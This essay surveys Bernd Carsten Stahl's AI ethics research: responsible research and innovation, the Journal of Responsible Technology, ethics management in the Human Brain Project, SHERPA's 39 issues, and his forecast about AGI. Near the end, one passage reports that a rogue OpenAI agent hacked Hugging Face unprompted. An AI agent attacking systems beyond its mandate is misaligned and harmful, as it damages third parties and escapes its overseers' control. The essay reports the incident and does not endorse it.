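# Bernd Carsten Stahl's AI ethics research and the Journal of Responsible Technology

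## Stahl, responsible innovation and the founding of the journal

Bernd Carsten Stahl, Professor of Critical Research in Technology at the University of Nottingham, works on the ethics of computing and artificial intelligence (AI). In 2020 he and Marina Jirotka, a professor of human-centred computing at the University of Oxford, launched the *Journal of Responsible Technology*, an academic journal about how people shape technology and can use it well. Stahl's view of AI ethics rests largely on two European research projects, the Human Brain Project and SHERPA, and on his book *Artificial Intelligence for a Better Future*. All of this draws on responsible research and innovation (RRI), the effort to align research and innovation with society's values and needs while the work is under way.

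Stahl had already belonged to the Human Brain Project since 2013 by the time he and Jirotka wrote the journal's opening editorial, *The need for responsible technology* (2020), which appeared online on 1 July. The first issue followed in October and the book in March 2021. The editorial therefore cannot have drawn on the published book, although Stahl may well have had some of its ideas in mind.

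Stahl served as an officer in the German army from 1987 to 1997, according to his University of Nottingham profile, and then took a doctorate at the University of Witten/Herdecke. From 2000 he also lectured at University College Dublin, in the German and information systems departments simultaneously. He joined De Montfort University in Leicester in 2003 and directed its Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility from July 2010 to September 2022. Since October 2022 he has worked at Nottingham, where he leads the Responsible Digital Futures research group.

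The word "critical" in his job title refers to a tradition in the study of information systems, meaning computer systems and the organisations that use them. Researchers in this tradition ask whose interests a system serves and who loses power through it, and they want to change bad conditions as well as describe them. A critical researcher studying software that tracks warehouse staff, for example, would ask what the staff can no longer refuse, as well as whether the software speeds up the work. Stahl's *The ethical nature of critical research in information systems* (2008) and *Critical responsible innovation* (2024) both discuss the researcher's own part in such work.

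### Responsible research and innovation

RRI developed around contested fields such as nanotechnology, geoengineering and synthetic biology, and spread to computing later. ORBIT, a British observatory for RRI that Jirotka and Stahl lead, takes its definition from René von Schomberg, who describes RRI as a transparent, interactive process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to one another so that the results are ethical, sustainable and socially desirable. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten's *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013) divided the process into anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds much British computing research, turned these into the verbs anticipate, reflect, engage and act (AREA). Jirotka and Stahl use "respond" instead of "act".

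Suppose that a university team is building a robot that talks to older people at home and reminds them to take their medicine.

- Anticipate: the team works out possible effects in advance, for instance that relatives might visit less often once the robot is there.
- Reflect: the team members question their own purposes and assumptions. Do they want to relieve loneliness or to save a local council money, and why did they give the robot a woman's voice?
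- Engage: they bring in older people, carers and relatives while the design is still open.
- Respond: they change the project in the light of what they have learned, say by dropping a feature that reports every missed dose to the family.

A team that does everything on this list except the last item produces documents but doesn't change the robot. The University of Manchester's *Responsible Research & Innovation and AREA* guide recommends the approach especially for the planning stage. ORBIT explains that timing matters because people feel most of the consequences of a computer system when it goes into use, and by then its designers have ruled out most of the alternatives.

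Computing researchers had doubts about responsible innovation. Between 2011 and 2013, investigators at Oxford and De Montfort interviewed British computer scientists, from doctoral students to leading figures, as well as EPSRC managers and representatives of professional bodies. Jirotka, Stahl and colleagues drew on these interviews in *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age* (2017). Many interviewees welcomed questions that would help them think about their results. Some thought it inappropriate even to try to predict the effects of computing research, because people and companies use the technology in ways nobody foresaw. Others noted that a programmer can release software that spreads around the world the same day with hardly any oversight. Projects also split the work among so many people that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for the outcome, and digital systems merge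 so much that it is hard to tell what any one of them is for.

Jirotka, Stahl and colleagues sorted these worries under the "4 Ps" of product, process, people and purpose. A research team asks the AREA questions under each heading. For the robot, applying "anticipate" to the product raises the question about relatives' visits, and applying it to people raises the question of who will be responsible for a missed dose once the university has sold the design to a company.

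The same article lists several objections to RRI. Research does not move in a straight line from idea to product, so there may be no good moment to anticipate anything. Citizens of a democracy disagree about what is desirable. Organisers can misuse public engagement for their own ends, and RRI has its own values, which can set off power struggles in practice. Jirotka, Stahl and colleagues reply that RRI should not try to fix a universal definition of "responsible". They see it as a process that people adapt to each setting, and as a way to connect existing practices such as research ethics review and participatory design. That is a reasonable answer to the problem of disagreement, but without a common standard it is hard to show that a project has failed to be responsible, as long as its members have held the right conversations.

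It is also unclear how much effect the conversations have. Researchers at Cranfield University set up a pilot project, *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework*, because they had found little empirical work on whether training in responsible innovation changes design practice. RRI's own advocates make modest claims for it. An introduction on the University of Oxford computer science website includes a warning that RRI cannot predict the future or prevent every side effect.

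### From ORBIT to Elsevier

The interviews were part of an EPSRC project that Jirotka led, with Stahl as co-investigator. According to the University of Oxford, the project also built a network of researchers and a first RRI observatory to collect good practice. The successor was ORBIT, the Observatory for Responsible Research and Innovation in ICT (information and communications technology). It started in January 2017 with EPSRC funding and offered training, advice on research proposals and online resources. The entry for *Responsible research and innovation in the digital age* in Britain's 2021 research assessment describes ORBIT as a £450,000 project based on the article's framework.

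Jirotka and Stahl presented ORBIT at the Palace of Westminster on 30 January 2018. In De Montfort University's *DMU and Oxford University to lead significant new technology ethics project*, Stahl justified ORBIT by arguing that if society spends large sums on research, it has a right to know about the work and take part in it. This argument is strong for a university laboratory funded by public grants but weaker for a company that spends its own money, although Stahl held that companies also have a duty to consider society's needs.

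ORBIT had its own journal, which charged neither readers nor authors, a model known as platinum open access. In 2020 Jirotka and Stahl replaced it with the *Journal of Responsible Technology*, which Elsevier publishes on ORBIT's behalf. Around the same time, ORBIT's leaders set up a not-for-profit company, ORBIT-RRI Ltd, to carry on the work after the grant ended in early 2022. Its members are De Montfort, Oxford and three directors, including Stahl, and its income now comes mainly from training courses.

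Under Elsevier, readers still pay nothing, but authors pay a charge for each article (gold open access). Jirotka and Stahl knew that their colleagues would dislike this, since the European Commission counts open science among the "keys" of RRI. They explained that a small team with limited resources had struggled to keep up with the demands of modern peer review, and that a professional publisher could guarantee quality and consistency. Elsevier would waive charges for some authors, including those in countries that qualify for Research4Life, a programme that gives poorer countries access to research. Jirotka and Stahl judged that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks and invited papers on fairness and distribution in technology. Their experience explains why the journal needed more staff and money, but not why authors should be the ones to pay. A scholar without a grant in a rich country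 may find the charge as hard to meet as one whom the waiver covers.

The first editorial board of the *Journal of Responsible Technology* had 29 scholars, with Jirotka and Stahl as co-editors-in-chief, according to an announcement by Temple University's Klein College of Media and Communication (2020). Steven Umbrello became managing editor on 1 July 2021, according to TU Delft's record of the journal. Stahl's Nottingham profile lists his directorship of ORBIT but no post at the journal, so he may no longer edit it. ORBIT remains the journal's academic partner.

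### The inaugural editorial

Jirotka and Stahl begin with the old idea that humans are tool-makers. They argue that tools are not neutral, because they change what people can do, how people see the world and what kind of society they live in. They take the idea that ethics exists to promote human flourishing, or living well, from the virtue ethics of the ancient Greek philosophers. This leads to the journal's main question of how technology can help people flourish. Stahl defended that purpose at greater length in his 2021 book.

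A few lines later, Jirotka and Stahl write that the journal presumes no particular ethical, social or political position. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Someone who believes in strict individual rights may hold that secret surveillance is wrong even if everyone under it lives well, so for them flourishing is the wrong place to start. The editors do introduce flourishing with an "if" and welcome contributions from any position, so authors can reject the premise and still publish. But the editors' own questions, about what is "conducive or detrimental to human happiness", favour one family of ethical theories.

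Their more distinctive suggestion, which they had also made with colleagues in 2017, is that responsibility forms a network of relationships, some long established and others new or just emerging. Facial recognition, one of the editorial's examples of a technology with countless uses, shows why a network may describe responsibility better than a chain of command. The developers are responsible for the system's error rates, the police force that buys it for where it puts the cameras, and the legislature for the limits on both. The police can hardly meet their responsibility if the developers conceal the error rates. The interviewees of 2011 to 2013 had complained that so many people share the work that nobody is accountable. Treating responsibility as a network partly answers them, because it means working out how the various duties fit together instead of searching for one culprit. Somebody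 still has to see that the duties are defined, coordinated and met, a task that Stahl calls meta-responsibility.

Jirotka and Stahl allow that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason across the full range of tasks that humans can, might one day bear responsibility within this network. They find the matter interesting but call it "currently a marginal question", not least because existing technology was "nowhere near" the necessary capabilities. That judgement concerned the technology of 2020 and can go out of date. They also prefer questions about how people design and use technology because of their practical importance, and this reason would still hold if far more capable systems arrived. The phrase "responsible technology" is thus a little misleading as a title, since the editors mean responsible people and institutions.

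The cases they name are all of this human kind. They cite Edward Snowden's disclosures about state surveillance and the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data. They were writing during the Covid-19 pandemic, just after the British government had dropped its own contact-tracing technology for one from large internet companies.

Jirotka and Stahl want papers on such subjects from engineers and lawyers as much as from philosophers, so they ask for plain language, clear concepts and an explicit account of how authors reached their results. They also want practical insight. They agree that nothing is more practical than a good theory, but add that not every theory is practically relevant, and they would like authors to show how to tell which ones are. The editorial ends with the four activities of RRI and the hope that the journal will be a venue for all of them. A journal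 can host anticipation and reflection, but only people with control over a project can respond by changing it, and the demand for practical, readable papers makes most sense as an attempt to reach them.

### The outlook applied to digital transformation

Three years later, on 19 September 2023, the journal published an editorial that applied these ideas to digital transformation. *Responsibility of/in digital transformation* discusses cases where digital technology significantly changes an organisation or a society, as when a bank closes its branches and moves its customers to an app. Zimmer, Järveläinen, Stahl and colleagues (2023) complain that researchers usually measure the success of such a change by revenue or new customers. On that measure, the bank is responsible only to its shareholders, and emissions, electronic waste and staff stress count as side effects.

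Zimmer and colleagues start from the Latin root of "responsibility", *responsum*, a reply, and ask who owes a reply to whom, and about what. Responsibility *of* digital transformation concerns its outcomes, and whether they are improvements that society has reason to want. Responsibility *in* digital transformation concerns the process, and whether the people involved steer the change openly, regularly check the results against agreed criteria and correct the course when the results fall short. The process also includes the choice of means. For example, an environmental group that campaigns online against climate change causes emissions by doing so. Zimmer and colleagues would have it choose the option that conflicts least with its aims and be open about the trade-off.

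The 2023 editorial goes further than the 2020 one in setting a standard for judging outcomes. Zimmer and colleagues adopt the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They argue that such documents have democratic or legal legitimacy, which keeps a company from inventing convenient values of its own. Nor could a company survey everyone its technology might affect. The appeal to democracy is somewhat generous, since some of the governments that adopted the two texts at the United Nations were not democratic. Zimmer and colleagues admit that people who agree on principles may still disagree about the means and about whether a project has succeeded. The standard is also provisional, since their list of open research questions includes which reference points to use, and they offer no case in which an organisation has applied it.

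The 2023 argument replaces the first editorial's concept of flourishing with human rights and development goals, which an evaluator can check more easily. Zimmer and colleagues also ask organisations to take an "ecosystem perspective", citing an article that Stahl published in 2022, after his book. The July 2020 editorial uses the word "ecosystem" once, to mean the range of academic journals in the field.

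## Managing ethics in the Human Brain Project, 2013 to 2023

The Human Brain Project was a European research programme that combined neuroscience and computing. It ran from October 2013 to 30 September 2023, and Stahl led its ethics management. He and his colleagues used the project to try out meta-responsibility on working laboratories.

In *The Human Brain Project* (2019), Salles, Bjaalie and colleagues describe the project's aim as an integrated understanding of the human brain. The brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, too many for any one laboratory or method, so the project set out to build an infrastructure through which scientists could share data and run simulations. It also supported research on computers and robots that imitate the brain. In his lecture slides *Realising Ethics and Responsible Innovation in a Large Neuroinformatics Project* (2022), Stahl puts the European Commission's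 contribution at about €450 million and counts more than 100 partner organisations and 500 researchers. The often-quoted figure of a billion euros comes from the announcement of the award. In *Building a responsible innovation toolkit as project legacy* (2023), Stahl and Bitsch give a core budget of more than €400 million, which national and other funders were supposed to supplement.

In July 2014 several hundred scientists criticised the project in an open letter to the European Commission. Some critics doubted that anyone could simulate a human brain within ten years, and others objected that the same people controlled both the science and the management. After mediation, the project changed its leadership and concentrated on the infrastructure, later named EBRAINS.

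Some of the project's ethical questions were familiar ones about experiments on animals and human volunteers. Patient data raised harder ones, because the researchers wanted to search hospital records from several countries. Research on consciousness could help doctors assess patients who cannot respond, but it also raised the question of whether a robot with a partial model of a brain might feel anything. Salles and colleagues ask at what level of complexity it would be safer to assume that a machine has some moral status. Military use was a problem even though EU rules restricted the project to civil applications, because a method of reading brain signals that helps a paralysed patient communicate might also be useful to an interrogator.

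### Who did the ethics work

A group of neuroscientists, philosophers and social scientists planned the ethics programme at a meeting in Paris in 2011. Two of them, the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux and the philosopher Kathinka Evers, became its first leaders. The Human Brain Project (2023) reports in a catalogue of its ethics publications that the programme received about 5% of the budget.

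Changeux and Evers describe who led the Human Brain Project's work on ethics and society in their preface to *Ethics and Society in Brain Research* (2023), the project's collection of essays, mostly by participants. Nikolas Rose led the Foresight Lab at King's College London, which explored possible consequences of the research through interviews, workshops and short fictional scenarios. Evers led the work on neuroethics, including the study of concepts such as consciousness and simulation. Lars Klüver of the Danish Board of Technology led public engagement. Stahl was ethics director and led ethics management. When the project reorganised in 2020, Lise Bitsch and Arleen Salles took over leading its work on responsible research and innovation, and Stahl continued to run ethics coordination. An independent Ethics Advisory Board also commented on the project.

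This division roughly followed the AREA framework, with foresight as "anticipate", neuroethics as "reflect" and public engagement as "engage". In *Ethics Management and Responsible Research and Innovation in the Human Brain Project*, Rainey, Stahl and colleagues assigned "act" to ethics management because they thought the literature on responsible innovation neglected it.

The ethics managers sent a questionnaire to the people in charge of every research task. They entered the issues in a registry, asked for documents such as approvals for animal experiments, and followed up on anything missing. They also drew an "ethics map" that plotted how likely each issue was to arise against its probable effect on society. They rated animal experiments as unlikely to cause new problems because researchers already had rules for them. Where no rules existed, the managers drafted an action plan and negotiated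 it with the scientists. Each subproject had an ethics rapporteur, usually one of its own researchers, who passed concerns in both directions. Members of the public could register a concern on a website.

### From one responsibility to a network

*Embedding responsibility in intelligent systems* (Stahl, 2023), a paper in *Scientific Reports*, describes responsibility as a relation with several parts. When a neurologist records her patients' brain activity, for example, she is the subject of the relation, the person who is responsible. The object, what she is responsible for, is that every patient has given informed consent. She answers to an authority, her hospital's ethics committee, which judges her by a norm, in this case the law and the rules of research ethics. There is usually also a sanction, such as losing her permission to continue.

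Stahl adds that the responsibility in such relations may be legal, moral or part of a job. It may be for something that has already gone wrong or for something that people ought to prevent. The neurologist may have taken it on herself, or someone else may have given it to her.

Now suppose she sends her recordings to the Human Brain Project. A data curator in another country is responsible for removing the patients' names, the platform's operator for controlling who can log in, and a scientist who reuses the recordings for keeping to the agreed purpose. They may work under different national laws and report to different authorities. Even if they all do their jobs properly, the patients could still be wronged. For example, the consent form might allow only epilepsy research, but if nobody has told the curator to pass that restriction on, another laboratory could unknowingly use the recordings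 for something else.

Meta-responsibility is the task of finding and closing such gaps. Stahl wrote in 2013, and repeated in 2023, that it aims to "shape, maintain, develop, coordinate and align" the processes, people and responsibilities involved in research. An ethics manager with this task would leave the neurologist to collect the consent forms, but would make sure that the forms record any restriction, that the curator has a duty to pass it on and that somebody checks it before the data go to a new user.

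Rainey and colleagues made the same point to the project's scientists, answering the question of who is responsible for ethics in the project with "You are!" The leaders of each study remained accountable to their local ethics authorities, and the ethics managers were responsible for how all these duties worked together.

The theory behind this is discourse ethics, associated with the German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas, who base the justification of norms on open discussion among the people concerned. In *Beyond Research Ethics*, Stahl, Akintoye and colleagues (2019) recommend continuing dialogue as an alternative to ordinary ethics review. They object, among other things, that formal approval tends to end discussion of an ethical question just when the research begins.

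Rainey and colleagues hold that if the discussion fails, everyone who contributed shares the responsibility for putting it right. This is a weakness in their account, because each person can easily leave a shared duty to the others, which is the problem that meta-responsibility is meant to solve. The project was firmer in practice than in theory, because its registry listed a responsible researcher, an action and a timeline for each issue.

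### How data governance changed

Data governance, the rules and roles that determine who may use which data and how, is an example of the whole process. Neuroscientists hoped to find "signatures" of brain disease in hospital records, patterns that would separate disorders more accurately than symptoms do. But the patients might never have agreed to such broad use of their data. Rose's Foresight Lab raised the problem in a 2015 report on future medicine, which found that people generally supported the use of their data for medical research but were less willing if the benefits became private property.

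Data protection became urgent before the project launched its online platforms in March 2016. According to Rainey and colleagues, the ethics manager prompted the creation of a working group on the issue. Its main result was a set of terms and conditions for the Collaboratory, the project's shared online workspace. Members of the ethics programme and the advisory board then wrote a joint Opinion on data protection and privacy and presented it to the project's directorate. The Science and Infrastructure Board, a governing body, approved a project-wide data governance working group coordinated by ethics management. The management also accepted the group's proposals for a data policy manual and a data protection officer.

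Salles and colleagues report that by 2019 the officer was helping researchers assess privacy risks, a compliance manager was checking compliance with the Commission's requirements, and the project had separate review procedures for human research data, clinical data, animal data and models. Designers planned the medical platform so that scientists could query hospital databases without access to personal information. In *Responsible Data Governance of Neuroscience Big Data*, Fothergill, Knight and colleagues (2019) explain that a single check at the start is not enough because consent and animal protection matter when scientists collect data, privacy when they analyse them, and credit and intellectual property when they share them.

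The Foresight Lab raised the concern, ethics management brought the right people together, the governing bodies decided, and scientists had to handle data differently. This is a good example of meta-responsibility, though not a pure one, because the EU was replacing its data protection law with the stricter General Data Protection Regulation at the time, and the project would have needed many of these measures anyway.

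Public engagement had a less certain effect. Between autumn 2021 and summer 2022, the Danish Board of Technology consulted more than 450 citizens and 25 experts in six countries. Their recommendations included an independent European board to control the collection and sharing of brain data. In the Human Brain Project's collection, the organisers treat such a board as one option for EBRAINS and suggest the existing data governance framework as another source of ideas.

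### Responsibility without a responsible ecosystem

In the 2023 paper, Stahl extends meta-responsibility from a single project to AI in general, which he describes as an ecosystem. His example is software that detects fraud for banks and insurers. As with facial recognition, the duties form a network. The developer may be best placed to notice that the software disadvantages people of a certain race or gender, her employer must obey data protection law, and a supervisory authority sets and enforces requirements.

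Stahl rejects the idea that the ecosystem as a whole is responsible for a wrongful accusation of fraud. Philosophers usually require a responsible subject to be aware of its situation, act rationally, respond to reward and punishment, and have the power to change things. A loose collection of banks, programs and regulators does not meet these conditions, and nobody could punish it as a whole.

Stahl responds by redefining "responsible" for ecosystems. He calls an ecosystem responsible if its structure ensures that somebody answers for each ethically relevant use or result. Programmers, companies and regulators keep their existing duties, and meta-responsibility makes those duties support one another. For this, the ecosystem needs clear boundaries in time, technology and geography; up-to-date technical, legal and ethical knowledge; and governance that can adapt to new developments.

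The Human Brain Project came close to meeting these requirements. Grant agreements fixed its membership and duration, the ethics programme supplied knowledge, and the governing bodies could change the rules. The project also had a team, which Stahl's list omits, with a budget to coordinate everyone else's responsibilities, and a funder that could demand better work. AI as a whole has no such team. Stahl leaves open whether a responsible ecosystem needs its own subject, someone who can be held to account for the whole. Without one, it is hard to see who would notice a missing responsibility. He also admits that a new theory changes nothing by itself and asks for research on how to put it into practice.

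### Did the programme change the science?

Most of the evidence on this comes from people who worked in the programme. Rainey and colleagues, writing fairly early on, found that researchers seemed largely happy to discuss ethics and no longer saw it as a box-ticking exercise. They also found the work extremely labour-intensive and had trouble turning reflection into action.

In the Human Brain Project's collection, William Knight reports that the Commission's reviewers found the early attempts at compliance unsatisfactory. The ethics managers then began to collect details of every task systematically and held yearly meetings with the scientists. In May 2022 the project received the top rating, "excellent", in its external ethics review for the first time, though the rating mainly concerns compliance.

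Some participants also worried about compliance. Two of the lessons Stahl lists from 2013 to 2020 are that compliance issues tend to dominate the agenda and that success is difficult to prove. Members of the Foresight Lab tried to keep their work separate from ethics management, which they regarded as essentially an audit. They needed the scientists' trust and thought they would lose it if people took them for inspectors.

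Three former members of the advisory bodies, Berit Bringedal, Markus Christen and Josep Domingo-Ferrer, are more critical. The project began with two ethics committees whose mandates were so vague that they spent their first period working out what to do. The committees merged in 2015. The members were unpaid volunteers and never had an overview of all the personal data the project was collecting. They helped set up the post of ombudsperson and a system for reporting concerns, but found no good remedy for exaggerated promises or the feeling that the project was too big to fail.

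Considerable evidence supports the objection that the programme coordinated compliance without changing the science. Some of the main lines of research had started in 2005, so the scientists had chosen their direction long before the ethicists arrived. Many scientists told the Foresight Lab that their work was too basic, and its applications too unpredictable, for distant social consequences to affect what they did now. The project's biggest change of course followed the protest by other neuroscientists in 2014. In their retrospective essay, Christine Aicardi, Rose and colleagues say that they raised awareness among some researchers, but that foresight still needs mechanisms to influence research priorities.

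In one clear case, the Foresight Lab's work changed the project's science. In 2015 the lab brought the project's brain modellers together with outsiders, some of whom deeply distrusted the project. The discussions led to contact with the team behind The Virtual Brain, a separate simulation platform that later joined the project and became a key part of it. The lab achieved this by reconciling rival researchers, not by raising an ethical objection. The organisation also changed. Under a programme led by Karin Grasenick, the share of women among scientists in leadership positions rose from 16% in September 2017 to 36% in January 2022. A working group on dual use, meaning research that could be used for harm as well as good, looked beyond military applications to political, security and intelligence uses.

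The objection therefore applies more to ethics management than to the programme as a whole. Stahl's team mostly aligned duties researchers already had, and this kind of work is unlikely to change anyone's research question.

Looking back in 2023, Stahl recalls that the team had rejected a "laundry list" of expected ethical issues because it might never end. He would now favour one, since he finds that most issues are familiar and change slowly. Yet his 2022 slides mark AI as a new ethical issue since 2021, although the Foresight Lab had written about its effects on employment, care and warfare in 2016. Apparently, branches of the programme did not always draw on each other's findings when setting their agendas.

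René von Schomberg, whose definition of responsible research and innovation ORBIT uses, wrote an outsider's criticism of the project for the collection. He says the project has made research more responsible but has not yet achieved responsible innovation. He fears that companies will use its open data to develop devices that stimulate the brain, without knowing how the devices affect it, and will keep their algorithms secret. He proposes a code of conduct for companies that use the data. In Stahl's terms, the project had a well-developed network of responsibilities internally, but the network was weak where companies take over the work.

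### What passed to EBRAINS

EBRAINS, the infrastructure that continued after the project ended, offers researchers brain data, digital atlases, simulation tools and access to supercomputers. It is based in Brussels and has partner institutions across Europe. Knight reports that EBRAINS had adopted the project's compliance process by early 2023. The data governance rules, 17 training modules and two online toolkits were also ready for its users.

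The broader ethics work had less secure prospects. The board of EBRAINS adopted an ethics and society vision, drawn up by a task force, that commits the infrastructure to human rights, dialogue with patients and the public, and early attention to the effects of research. The task force also helped to outline a permanent ethics and society committee. But the project's ethics team would not be there to run the training after the Commission's funding ended, and EBRAINS acknowledged before the project closed that it would need money from more than one source to carry out the vision. Compliance therefore had the best chance of lasting, although Stahl thought it already took up too much of the agenda.

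## What the SHERPA project found and proposed

From 2018 to 2021, while managing ethics at the Human Brain Project, Stahl coordinated SHERPA, an EU project on the ethics of AI. Its researchers studied smart information systems (SIS), which combine AI with big data analytics. One example is an insurer's program that estimates a driver's risk from millions of past claims. They wanted to know what ethical problems AI raises in general, not only in a single research programme like the Human Brain Project, and what lawmakers and companies should do about them.

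SHERPA had 11 partners from six European countries, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. The partners came from universities, industry, civil society, standards bodies, ethics committees and the arts. The researchers began with case studies and scenarios of how people might live with these systems in future. They then consulted outsiders through interviews, an online survey and a Delphi study, a survey of experts that starts with open questions and narrows and ranks the answers over several rounds. In slides from March 2020, SHERPA reported more than 45 interviews and over 1,000 survey respondents. Finally, the researchers drew up proposals, discussed them in focus groups and campaigned for the most promising.

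### Ten case studies and a panel of experts

Two of these studies supplied most of the project's list of ethical issues, according to Stahl's book chapter *Ethical Issues of AI* (2021). The ten case studies looked at organisations that used AI in employee monitoring, government, agriculture, sustainable development, science, insurance, energy, media, retail and manufacturing. For each case, the researchers interviewed at least two people (42 in all), aiming for one technical expert who understood the system and one manager who understood the organisation. Other team members reviewed each draft to make the cases comparable.

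Stahl takes one example from Mark Ryan and Anya Gregory, who both worked on the case studies. A city uses AI to guide visitors along routes that avoid congestion and keep them safe. Both aims are good, but the system also reduces people's freedom to choose their own way, perhaps without their noticing. If it leads them away from a district that depends on tourism, the cafés there lose customers, even though their owners never used the system. A programmer could explain how the software chooses a route, but it might take someone who knows the city to think of the cafés, so it makes sense to interview both. However, the interviewees all belonged to the organisations under study, so the interviews were unlikely to capture the café owners' own view.

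The first round of the Delphi study ran from November 2019 to January 2020. The researchers asked experts to name the "three most important ethical or human rights issues" that AI or big data raises, and added four questions about remedies. Stahl writes that they approached 250 experts, of whom 93 engaged with the survey and 41 gave usable answers. *Delphi Study Report* (Santiago, Stahl and colleagues, 2020) gives the first two figures as 231 and 100, but also reports 41 usable answers.

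Lack of transparency came up 19 times, privacy and bias 17 times each, and the loss of human decision-making 12 times. Only one person mentioned physical injury, in connection with self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. Nobody mentioned damage to the environment or the abuse of workers who mine the raw materials and make the devices. The researchers added these issues from SHERPA's other work, so the final list partly reflects their own judgement of what the experts had overlooked.

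### The 39 issues

After merging similar answers, the researchers had 39 issues and wrote a one-paragraph definition of each. By subject, they fall roughly into eight groups.

| Subject | Issues |
|---|---|
| Personal data | Lack of privacy; misuse of personal data; lack of informed consent; contested ownership of data; problems of control and use of data and systems |
| Reliability | Poor-quality data; inaccurate data; inaccurate predictive recommendations; inaccurate non-individual recommendations; security problems; problems of integrity |
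| Fairness and rights | Bias and discrimination; unfairness; harm to vulnerable groups; violation of end users' human rights; violation of human rights in the supply chain; lack of access to public services |
| Control and accountability | Lack of transparency; lack of accountability and liability; loss of human decision-making; loss of freedom and autonomy; lack of trust |
| Economy and power | Disappearance of jobs; concentration of economic power; power asymmetries; unequal power relations; cost to innovation |
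| Public life | Harm to democracy; harm to the justice system; lack of access to and freedom of information |
| Physical and social harm | Harm to physical integrity; harm to health; reduced human contact; harm to the environment; military use; criminal and malicious use |
| Other | "Awakening" of AI; unintended and unforeseeable harm; prioritisation of the "wrong" problems |

The number 39 means little in itself because some of the items overlap. "Power asymmetries" and "unequal power relations" are hard to tell apart, and bias is a form of unfairness. Stahl points out more serious limits. The list contains no reasons why people consider each item an ethical problem. Less human contact, for example, may be bad for a lonely patient but welcome to someone who would rather renew a licence online. The items also differ in likelihood. Inaccurate data are certain to occur, while harm to democracy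 is a diffuse worry, and it isn't always clear who should deal with it. The list also doesn't rank the issues by priority.

In the second Delphi round, in spring 2020, the researchers tried to rank the issues. Participants scored each issue from 1 to 5 for reach (how many people it affects), significance (how much it affects them) and attention (how likely it is to cause public debate), and the researchers averaged the three scores. Misuse of personal data came first with 4.05, followed by lack of privacy with 3.96. Prioritisation of the "wrong" problems came last with 2.81.

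This ranking is weak evidence of what matters most. Only 26 people gave usable answers, and all the scores fall within 1.24 points of each other on a five-point scale. The scores also count public attention, so an issue scores lower if the public overlooks it. This is partly why human rights violations in the supply chain scored 3.00. The "awakening" of AI came last for both reach and significance, but it came fourth for attention and so scored slightly higher, at 3.01.

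### What the experts wanted done

The same participants scored 52 possible remedies for desirability, feasibility and probability. Regulation had been the most common suggestion in the first round, but regulatory measures now scored lowest on all three criteria. A specialist regulator for the safety of algorithms scored only 3.07. Investigative journalism scored highest, at 4.48, and none of the 18 regulatory measures made the top 15.

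In autumn 2020, 43 people each chose up to three of those fifteen for immediate action. Sixteen chose systematic methods for testing AI, thirteen chose guidelines and toolkits for managing projects, and ten chose dialogue with stakeholders, the people and groups with an interest in the technology. Nobody could choose regulation because it was no longer on the list. At least 17 of the 43 had given no usable scores in the previous round, so the results don't show one group gradually reaching agreement. Participation had been a problem throughout, and nobody claimed the €10 voucher the researchers had offered for completing the long second questionnaire.

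Santiago and colleagues were not surprised that the "softest options" won, since these are cheap and easy to start. SHERPA still recommended stronger EU regulation and a new agency, based on its other research. Departing from the experts' ranking was awkward, but there was a good reason for it. The participants had marked regulation down most heavily for probability, with an average of 2.79, and they were too pessimistic. In April 2021, about six months after the study ended, the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a general law on AI. However, the participants had also given regulation the lowest average for desirability, and the Commission's proposal doesn't show that they were wrong about that.

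Stahl, Brooks and Hatzakis concluded in their 2023 journal article on the study, *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, that clear priorities are difficult to define. They suggested paying more attention to how the parts of AI ecosystems affect one another, the approach Stahl had taken in his book.

### Three groups of issues

Stahl sorts the issues by the kind of AI that causes them. He begins with machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Such systems need large amounts of data, and even their developers often cannot explain or predict what they will do. These features lead to problems with privacy, bias, security and reliability. Stahl cites researchers who claimed they could identify people's sexual orientation from their Facebook friendships. If that is possible, people can no longer keep such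 facts private just by not disclosing them. He also describes software that matches a trained pathologist at detecting signs of disease in research conditions, with carefully labelled data, but may do worse in an ordinary clinic.

A larger group of issues comes from "living in a digital world". They concern socio-technical systems, in which people, organisations and technical artefacts work together. Most of these issues would exist to some extent without AI. They include unemployment, the power of large technology companies, autonomous weapons and the replacement of human carers by robots. The tourist routes and search engines also belong in this group. Even a search company with no wish to manipulate anyone has to put some results first, and so influences what people regard as relevant and what they do next.

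Stahl calls the remaining issues "metaphysical" because they concern the nature of humans and machines. He connects them mainly with AGI, and they include whether a machine that reasons as widely as a human could be conscious or morally responsible for what it does. He argues that humans have ethics because they are vulnerable, mortal beings who can feel empathy with others like themselves. On this view, a machine would have to share these characteristics to be a moral agent, and greater computing power would not provide them. The position is coherent, but it depends on his account of ethics. Someone who thinks moral agency requires only understanding reasons and being able to act on them could reach a different conclusion about the same machine.

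Stahl presents the three groups as a rough guide and says that other arrangements are possible. He also orders them in time, which depends on a forecast, with machine learning raising the most immediate issues and AGI the most distant.

### The forecast about AGI

In the 2021 chapter, Stahl wrote that progress towards AGI was "exceedingly slow". He did not expect most experts to accept any technology as AGI "during the coming decades", so he did not consider the metaphysical issues particularly urgent. He was not convinced that AGI was possible with the technology of the time, but admitted that he could not prove it.

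He misjudged the pace of progress. By late 2026, less than six years later, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. It could also do serious damage without anyone ordering it to. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that a rogue OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

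The forecast about AGI itself is harder to assess, because it depends on what most experts will agree to call AGI and covers decades that have only just begun. Experts with different definitions can disagree about whether the same system qualifies, for example one that proves new theorems but fails at some ordinary office work. Stahl could even be right only because experts keep raising their standards, in which case people who relied on the forecast could still be unprepared for powerful AI.

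A year after the book, Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues wrote in *A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the possibility of conscious machines that improve themselves was highly contested. They added that such machines might be impossible with current technology, and they gave no timescale. This was more cautious than the 2021 forecast, but they did not withdraw that forecast.

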